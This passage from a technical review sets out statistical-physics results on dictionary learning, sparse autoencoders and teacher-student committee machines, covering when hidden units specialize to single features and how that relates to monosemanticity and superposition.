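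The approximation treats the entries of WX as independent Gaussian variables. Each entry is a sum over n features, so it is close to Gaussian. But entries in the same row of WX share a row of W, and entries in the same column share a column of X, so they aren't independent. Although the correlation between any two entries is weak, when m and N grow in proportion to n there are so many entries that the combined effect of the correlations doesn't vanish.

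Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising*, located the error. Several of them had worked on the original formulas. They expanded the free entropy in powers of the interaction between the unknown factors. Stopping at second order reproduces the earlier formulas. For the simpler problem of recovering W from a noisy copy of WW^T, the third order contains a sum over triples of coordinates,

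Σ g_ab g_bc g_ca,

where g_ab measures how far the estimate of entry (a, b) is from the data, and each term also carries the uncertainties of the estimates. If the entries g_ab were independent, positive and negative terms would cancel. For a matrix with the structure of WW^T they don't, and the sum stays as large as the terms that the earlier formulas keep, however large the system is. For Y = WX, the first missing terms appear at fourth order.

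They checked this by estimating WW^T when W has Gaussian entries, a case where the exact answer is known. The earlier formulas gave an error larger than the true minimum, and adding the third-order term reduced the discrepancy. The discrepancy was small when n was much larger than m, because the entries of WW^T are then almost independent.

That is encouraging for networks with many features per dimension, but the test gives little information about whether the feature directions can be learned. Rotating the n columns of a Gaussian W among themselves changes neither WW^T nor the probability of W, so the individual feature vectors cannot be recovered in this case, whatever the noise.

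### Newer theories

In *Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (2021), Barbier and Macris replaced the single-number overlaps with matrices of overlaps, described by their singular values. Maillard and colleagues considered the resulting formula closed and conjecturally exact for Gaussian noise, but noted that nobody had yet solved it numerically for the cases of interest.

Another method, Camilli and Mézard's decimation, builds on the associative memories of the previous section. A Hopfield network that stores the feature vectors as patterns has WW^T as its connection matrix, and decimation retrieves the patterns one at a time from a noisy version of this matrix. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024) report in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* that decimation works when the signal is strong, there are few features per dimension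 and the entries of W have a distinctive distribution, such as ±1. Its running time grows exponentially with the size of the system. It also omits a constraint that keeps the estimated patterns nearly perpendicular, so two estimates can converge to the same pattern.

Barbier and colleagues then studied the full phase diagram for a noisy WW^T and found two phases. A noisy WW^T provides roughly the same information as the covariance of the hidden vectors, so the sparsity of X no longer helps. Only the distribution of the entries of W can distinguish W from its rotations.

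When the signal is weak, in what they call the denoising phase, the best estimate of WW^T keeps the eigenvectors of the noisy matrix and corrects only its eigenvalues. The error depends on the distribution of W's entries only through their mean and variance, and W itself cannot be recovered. When the signal is stronger, in the factorisation phase, a better estimate of WW^T exists and W can be recovered, up to harmless ambiguities. They conjecture that the old mean-field equations are exact in this phase. Their complete theory uses the exact Gaussian result in the first phase and the mean-field equations in the second.

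The evidence comes from Monte Carlo simulations with 10 to 40 dimensions and half as many features as dimensions. For ±1 entries, the error matched the Gaussian result up to a certain signal strength, then fell below it, more steeply in larger systems. The simulations reached the lower error only when they started with enough information about the true W, so the factorisation phase appears to be hard to reach. These systems are small, and they are not in superposition because they have fewer features than dimensions.

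For entries with finitely many values, correcting only the eigenvalues is provably suboptimal at some signal strengths. The data can't give more information about W than the entropy of W, which is one bit per entry for ±1 entries, whereas in the Gaussian case the information grows without limit as the signal gets stronger. This refutes Semerjian's conjecture that only the mean and variance matter. The position of the transition and the exactness of the mean-field equations beyond it remain conjectures.

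In sparse dictionary learning, fewer samples than the counting bound can't be enough, because the bound doesn't depend on the faulty approximation, but the claim that slightly more samples are enough does. If the symmetric problem is a guide, the formulas are most reliable for nearly correct solutions and least reliable for estimates that contain little information. AMP starts from such estimates, so its thresholds of 2 and 3.84 samples per feature are more doubtful than the counting bound.

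### Sparse autoencoders

Taken at face value, the formulas suggest that the amount of data is not the main obstacle for sparse autoencoders. With 4,096 dimensions, 100,000 features and 20 active on average, the counting bound is about 100,500 hidden vectors, and n²/m is 2.4 million, roughly the number of tokens in twenty novels. Applying the formulas here goes beyond the limit in which they were derived, where E grows in proportion to n.

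These numbers also apply only if all features are equally frequent. In 2.4 million samples, each of the 100,000 features would be active nearly 500 times. A feature a thousand times rarer would more likely than not be absent from the data. In practice, the rarest features of interest determine how much data a researcher needs.

A sparse autoencoder is also a weaker learner than the one in the theory. It isn't given n, p or the distribution of strengths, and Kabashima and colleagues warn that their analysis can break down when the assumed distributions are wrong. The autoencoder's single pass resembles only the first round of AMP, so even with the correct feature vectors it would fail on some inputs that AMP can decode. The theory also assumes a random W, but in a real network, training arranges the feature vectors.

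A more recent paper, *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), does not assume that W is random. It assumes that every hidden vector is an exact sum of at most k feature vectors with non-negative strengths, that W never shrinks a combination of up to 2k features by more than a fixed factor, and that the inputs include every set of k features with sufficiently varied strengths. It proves that no other dictionary can then describe all the inputs with fewer active features. A dictionary with fewer features in total must use at least 2k of them on some input.

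This shows that the feature directions are unique, but not that they can be found with a realistic amount of data. With 100,000 features and k = 20, there are about 4 × 10^81 possible sets of 20 features. The condition on W also excludes opposed pairs of features, because the two can cancel completely.

A second theorem by Peng and colleagues covers dictionaries too small to hold all the features. If such a dictionary has nearly the lowest possible error and the right number of active features, it approximately recovers the most common features, and a larger one recovers more of them. Narrow toy models similarly give vectors to the most frequent features first. The theorem requires that, for every two features, some inputs contain one without the other. A third theorem extends the result to hierarchies, such as "animal" and "dog", in which the narrower feature never occurs without the broader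 one.

The theorems predict that sparse autoencoders of different sizes should share many features, contrary to a common view that features are unstable and keep splitting into narrower ones as the autoencoder grows. Peng and colleagues tested the prediction on two text-embedding models, with autoencoders of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 features had a match in every larger one. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features. With principal component analysis, the overlap was mostly zero and at most 15%. In three hierarchies, including geography and biological species, both broad and narrow features were easiest to find at the two largest autoencoder sizes. Some broad features disappeared at intermediate sizes and reappeared at larger ones.

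The theory predicts stable features, but stability alone doesn't establish that the features come from the model rather than the autoencoder. Autoencoders with the same architecture and training objective could agree because they share the same biases. Other researchers have found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn partly different features when only the random seed changes. The theorem allows this for rare features and for autoencoders whose training ended far from the lowest error. A more direct test would use a toy model and compare every learned direction with the true one.

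## When does each hidden unit come to represent one feature?

To check whether a network has learned the true features, we need to know what they are. Physicists therefore use one network, the teacher, to label random inputs, and train a second network, the student, to reproduce the labels. Each hidden unit of the teacher counts as one true feature. For this purpose, the student succeeds if each of its hidden units comes to match one teacher unit.

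### The committee machine

Let the input x have d independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, usually Gaussian. The teacher has K hidden units with weight vectors t_1, …, t_K, which have length one and are perpendicular to each other. Its output is

y = (1/√K) Σ g(t_j · x),

where g is the activation function. This network is a soft committee machine. In the original committee machine, g is the sign function and the output is the majority vote of the units. The student has the same form, with weight vectors w_1, …, w_K, and learns from N labelled examples.

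The student–teacher overlap matrix, with entries w_i · t_j, summarises what the student has learned. In the unspecialized phase, every student unit overlaps equally with every teacher unit. In the specialized phase, each student unit matches one teacher unit. If we give each student unit the same number as its matching teacher unit, the diagonal entries have a large value R and the others a smaller value S. The difference Δ = R − S is the order parameter.

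Renumbering the student's hidden units doesn't change its output, so all K! ways of pairing student and teacher units are equally good. Specialization breaks this permutation symmetry because the student ends up with only one of these pairings.

### Why specialization needs enough examples

An unspecialized student can do fairly well. If every student unit has an overlap of 1/K with every teacher unit, the linear parts of the K student responses add up to the linear part of the teacher's output, and only the nonlinear part is wrong. A purely linear network has no nonlinear part to correct, and *The committee machine* (Aubin, Maillard and colleagues, 2018) shows that such networks never specialize.

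Specialization reduces the remaining error, but specialized weights fill a much smaller part of the space of possible weights. The free energy weighs these two effects against each other. Suppose that noisy training produces each set of weights with probability proportional to e^(−β × training error), where a small β (a high temperature) means a lot of noise. At high temperature, only the combination α = βN/(Kd) matters, which is the number of examples per weight multiplied by β. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* solved this case for sigmoidal (S-shaped) activations, and Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, compared them with ReLUs. For many hidden units, their formulas reduce to a free energy per weight of

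α ε(Δ) − ½ ln(1 − Δ²),

where ε(Δ) is the error on new inputs. The second term is the cost of specializing, and it starts as Δ²/2.

For ReLU units,

ε(Δ) = 1/4 − [√(1 − Δ²) + Δ arcsin Δ]/(2π) ≈ 0.091 − Δ²/(4π).

The error reduction and the cost are both proportional to Δ², so Δ becomes nonzero when the error reduction has the larger coefficient. The coefficients are equal at α = 2π. Above that value, Δ grows from zero in proportion to √(α − 2π), so the transition is continuous.

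For the sigmoidal function erf(x/√2),

ε(Δ) = 1/3 − 1/π + Δ/π − (2/π) arcsin(Δ/2) ≈ 0.015 − Δ³/(24π).

For small Δ, a reduction proportional to Δ³ can't outweigh an increase proportional to Δ², whatever the value of α. A slightly specialized student is therefore less favorable than an unspecialized one, so Δ has to jump at the transition. A strongly specialized minimum appears at α ≈ 61 and becomes lower than the unspecialized one at α ≈ 69, where Δ jumps from 0 to about 0.76 and the error falls from 0.015 to 0.009.

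| Activation | Hidden units | Specialized state appears at α | It has the lowest free energy from α | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | 2 | 23.7 | 23.7 | continuous |
| Sigmoidal | 5 | 44.3 | 46.6 | first-order |
| Sigmoidal | many | 61.0 | 69.1 | first-order |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | continuous |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | 6.2 | continuous |
| ReLU | many | 6.28 | 6.28 | continuous |

Rescaling an activation function also rescales α, so the smaller α values for ReLUs don't mean that they need less data. The important difference is whether the change is smooth or a jump.

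Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, used the replica method to remove the restriction to high temperature. The transition stays continuous, and the critical number of examples per weight is

N/(Kd) = 2π/β + (π − 2)/2.

At β = 1 this is 6.9. Without noise it falls to 0.57, or about one example for every two weights. The calculation assumes replica symmetry, and Afanah and Rosenow do not establish whether that assumption is stable.

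ReLU networks have a second solution. With many ReLU units, the free energy depends only on Δ², so a student with Δ close to −1 does as well as one with Δ close to 1. In the second solution, each student unit points opposite to a teacher unit. This works because ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, and the small overlaps of the other units supply the missing linear term z. Oostwal and colleagues found both solutions, with similar errors, in simulations with 50 inputs and 4 hidden units. A student can therefore predict the teacher's output well even though each of its units is active mainly when the matching teacher unit is inactive.

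### How the student gets stuck

When the transition is a jump, the unspecialized state remains a local minimum beyond it. Holm Schwarze and John Hertz found this in the original committee machine. Their *Statistical Mechanics of Learning in a Large Committee Machine* (1992) mainly studies units that each receive a separate block of inputs. Each unit then has a distinct role from the start, and the machine learns much like a single-layer network. If every unit receives every input, the units first have to take on different roles. *Generalization in large committee machines* (Hertz and Schwarze, 1993) studies this case and finds a sudden drop in the error when the units specialize, using an approximation that is accurate only at high temperature.

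*Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* used a replica calculation to confirm the drop at lower temperatures. The error first levels off when the number of examples is proportional to d, and it falls further only when the number of examples is proportional to Kd, the number of weights. The student then matches the teacher exactly if the weights can only be +1 or −1, and closely if they are continuous. For both kinds of weights, the poor solution remains a local minimum however many examples there are, and the time noisy training needs to escape it grows exponentially with system size.

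Schwarze and Hertz also trained soft committees with 45 inputs and 3 hidden units by gradient descent. The error averaged over 50 runs fell smoothly, but that average combined runs that had specialized with runs that were still stuck.

Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, derived exact equations for gradient descent that uses each example only once, in the limit of many inputs. With three sigmoidal units and a small learning rate, the student vectors all converge to nearly the same multiple of t_1 + t_2 + t_3, with an overlap of 0.26 with each teacher unit. The error then stays near 0.02. This symmetric state is a saddle point, so tiny differences between the units' random starting weights grow exponentially until each unit aligns with one teacher unit. The plateau lasts longer if the initial differences are smaller. For large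 K, its length is also proportional to K divided by the learning rate.

Raising the learning rate can shorten the plateau only up to a limit. In Saad and Solla's equations, the student fails to converge on the teacher if the rate exceeds about 5.4/K, so escaping the plateau takes on the order of K² examples per input dimension. The high-temperature theory gives the same scaling for sigmoidal units, because the unspecialized minimum disappears only at α ≈ 4πK, which again requires on the order of K²d examples.

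A third calculation also gives K²d. Aubin and colleagues compared approximate message passing (AMP) with the best possible student, which averages over all weights consistent with the data. For two hidden units with Gaussian weights, specialization is continuous at N = 2.04d, and AMP reaches the lowest possible error. For many hidden units, the specialized solution appears at N = 7.17Kd and becomes optimal at N = 7.65Kd, where the error can drop well below its plateau of 0.28. AMP stays on the plateau until N is at least of order K²d. With 1,000 inputs and 100 hidden units, about 765,000 examples contain enough information, but AMP needs on the order of ten million.

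Aubin and colleagues proved the replica formula behind these results for a fixed number of hidden units, subject to one technical assumption. The claim that no efficient algorithm can do better than AMP is a conjecture, as it was for dictionary learning.

### Wide hidden layers

The results so far assume that the student has far fewer hidden units (K) than inputs (d). If K grows in proportion to d, the number of weights is of order d², and so is the number of examples needed to learn them.

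Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, solved this case for the activation g(z) = z². Without noise, the student can predict the teacher perfectly once

N/d² > κ − κ²/2, where κ = K/d,

for κ up to 1, and once N/d² > 1/2 for wider networks. With 1,000 inputs and 500 hidden units, that is 375,000 examples. The threshold equals the number of independent quantities in the teacher's function. Below it, the smallest possible error falls smoothly towards zero, and an efficient algorithm that combines AMP with a method for cleaning up noisy matrices reaches this minimum.

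However, this student never specializes, no matter how many examples it is trained on. Its output is proportional to |Wx|², which depends only on W^T W, so rotating the hidden units doesn't change the output. The same ambiguity prevents us from recovering feature directions from the covariance of the hidden vectors. Perfect prediction therefore isn't evidence that each hidden unit represents one feature.

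Other activation functions remove the ambiguity. In *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025), Barbier, Camilli and colleagues found a sudden transition between two phases. With few examples, the student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and the error doesn't depend on how those weights are distributed. With more examples, the student's units align with the teacher's. The follow-up, *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (2025), explains the transition by splitting the activation function into linear, quadratic and higher-order parts. The student can learn the linear and quadratic parts without this alignment, but the higher-order parts act like noise in the labels until its units align.

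The follow-up also lets teacher units contribute unequally, by multiplying each unit j's response by a readout weight v_j before adding the responses. The larger |v_j| is, the more information the labels contain about that unit, and the fewer examples the student needs to match it. If the readout weights come in two sizes, there are two transitions. If they vary continuously, the units specialize one after another, starting with the largest |v_j|. Simulations with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units agreed well with these predictions, although Barbier and colleagues regard their formulas as approximations.

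Most of those simulations started close to the teacher's weights. With ReLU units and equal readout weights, simulations from random starting points stayed in the unspecialized state. Where standard training methods reached the specialized solution, the training time grew exponentially with d. For continuously varying readout weights, the evidence was inconclusive. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) estimates that the number of examples gradient descent needs grows as a power r of the width, with r greater than 2, which is again more than the order of d² examples that suffice in principle.

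*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) predicts that each layer of a deeper network has its own transition, starting with the layer nearest the input. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) finds a similar sequence in a simplified model of attention, the mechanism that language models use to combine information from different words. The attention heads pick up weaker and weaker features as the number of examples increases. The symmetry between heads can also break before any head specializes, so units can differ without representing separate features.

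### Specialized and monosemantic units

Interpretability researchers call a neuron monosemantic if it responds to only one feature. A specialized student unit is monosemantic if we count each teacher unit as a feature. Barbier and colleagues use "feature" in this way. In their work on deep networks, they ask which target features a network can learn from a given amount of data, and they describe this as a question of interpretability.

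There are similarities. Whether units represent single features can change abruptly, and the features that contribute most are represented first, much as narrow toy models represent the most frequent features first. But the review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2027) calls neuron specialization a "symmetry-breaking-like crossover" and notes that whether it is sharp depends on the model.

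Hidden units can mix features for different reasons. An unspecialized student has enough units, but it was trained on too few examples or its training is stuck. A toy model with superposition has unlimited examples but too few dimensions, and mixing features is its best solution. More data can therefore separate the features in the student but not in the toy model.

In the unspecialized phase, every student unit contains the same mixture of teacher units, so the overlap matrix has rank one, whereas the hidden dimensions of a toy model usually carry m independent mixtures of the n features. The standard toy model has no activation function in its hidden layer, which gives it the same freedom to rotate as the quadratic network, so single neurons needn't match features.

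A student with fewer units than the teacher comes closer to superposition. Saad and Solla analysed a student with m sigmoidal units and a teacher with n. After training, each student unit matches one teacher unit but also has an overlap of about 1/m with every unmatched teacher unit. With m = 10 and n = 12, each student unit has an overlap of about 0.98 with its matched unit and about 0.10 with each of the two unmatched units. The ten small overlaps with each unmatched unit add up to 1, so they reproduce the linear part of that unit's response. The error is therefore 0.02, compared with 0.33 if the student had no overlap with either unmatched unit.

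The student thus mixes features because it has too few units. This differs from superposition in the ReLU toy model because it relies on the sigmoidal function being nearly linear for typical inputs, not on features being rare. Not all narrow students mix features. In a teacher–student model with binary patterns, *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) finds that the student doesn't learn the surplus patterns at all.

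Making the inputs sparse may change little on its own. Aubin and colleagues' formula holds for any independent inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and a finite third moment, and rare features meet these conditions after centring and rescaling. Each teacher unit adds up many inputs, so its total is close to Gaussian even if the individual inputs are not.

The argument fails if each teacher unit reads only one rare feature. At p = 0.01, only about one example in a hundred contains direct information about such a unit, so the student would presumably need more examples to match it, as it does for a teacher unit with a small readout weight.

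The quadratic network of Scherlis and colleagues combines a narrow student with sparse inputs, although they didn't describe it in these terms. Their target, Σ v_i x_i², is a teacher with n units that have quadratic activations and each depend on one feature. Their network is a student with m such hidden units, trained on unlimited data. In these terms, their kurtosis threshold of 3 means that a narrow student uses superposition only if its inputs have heavier tails than a Gaussian. Even below the threshold, where m features each get their own dimension, a single unit can respond to several of them because the dimensions can be rotated.
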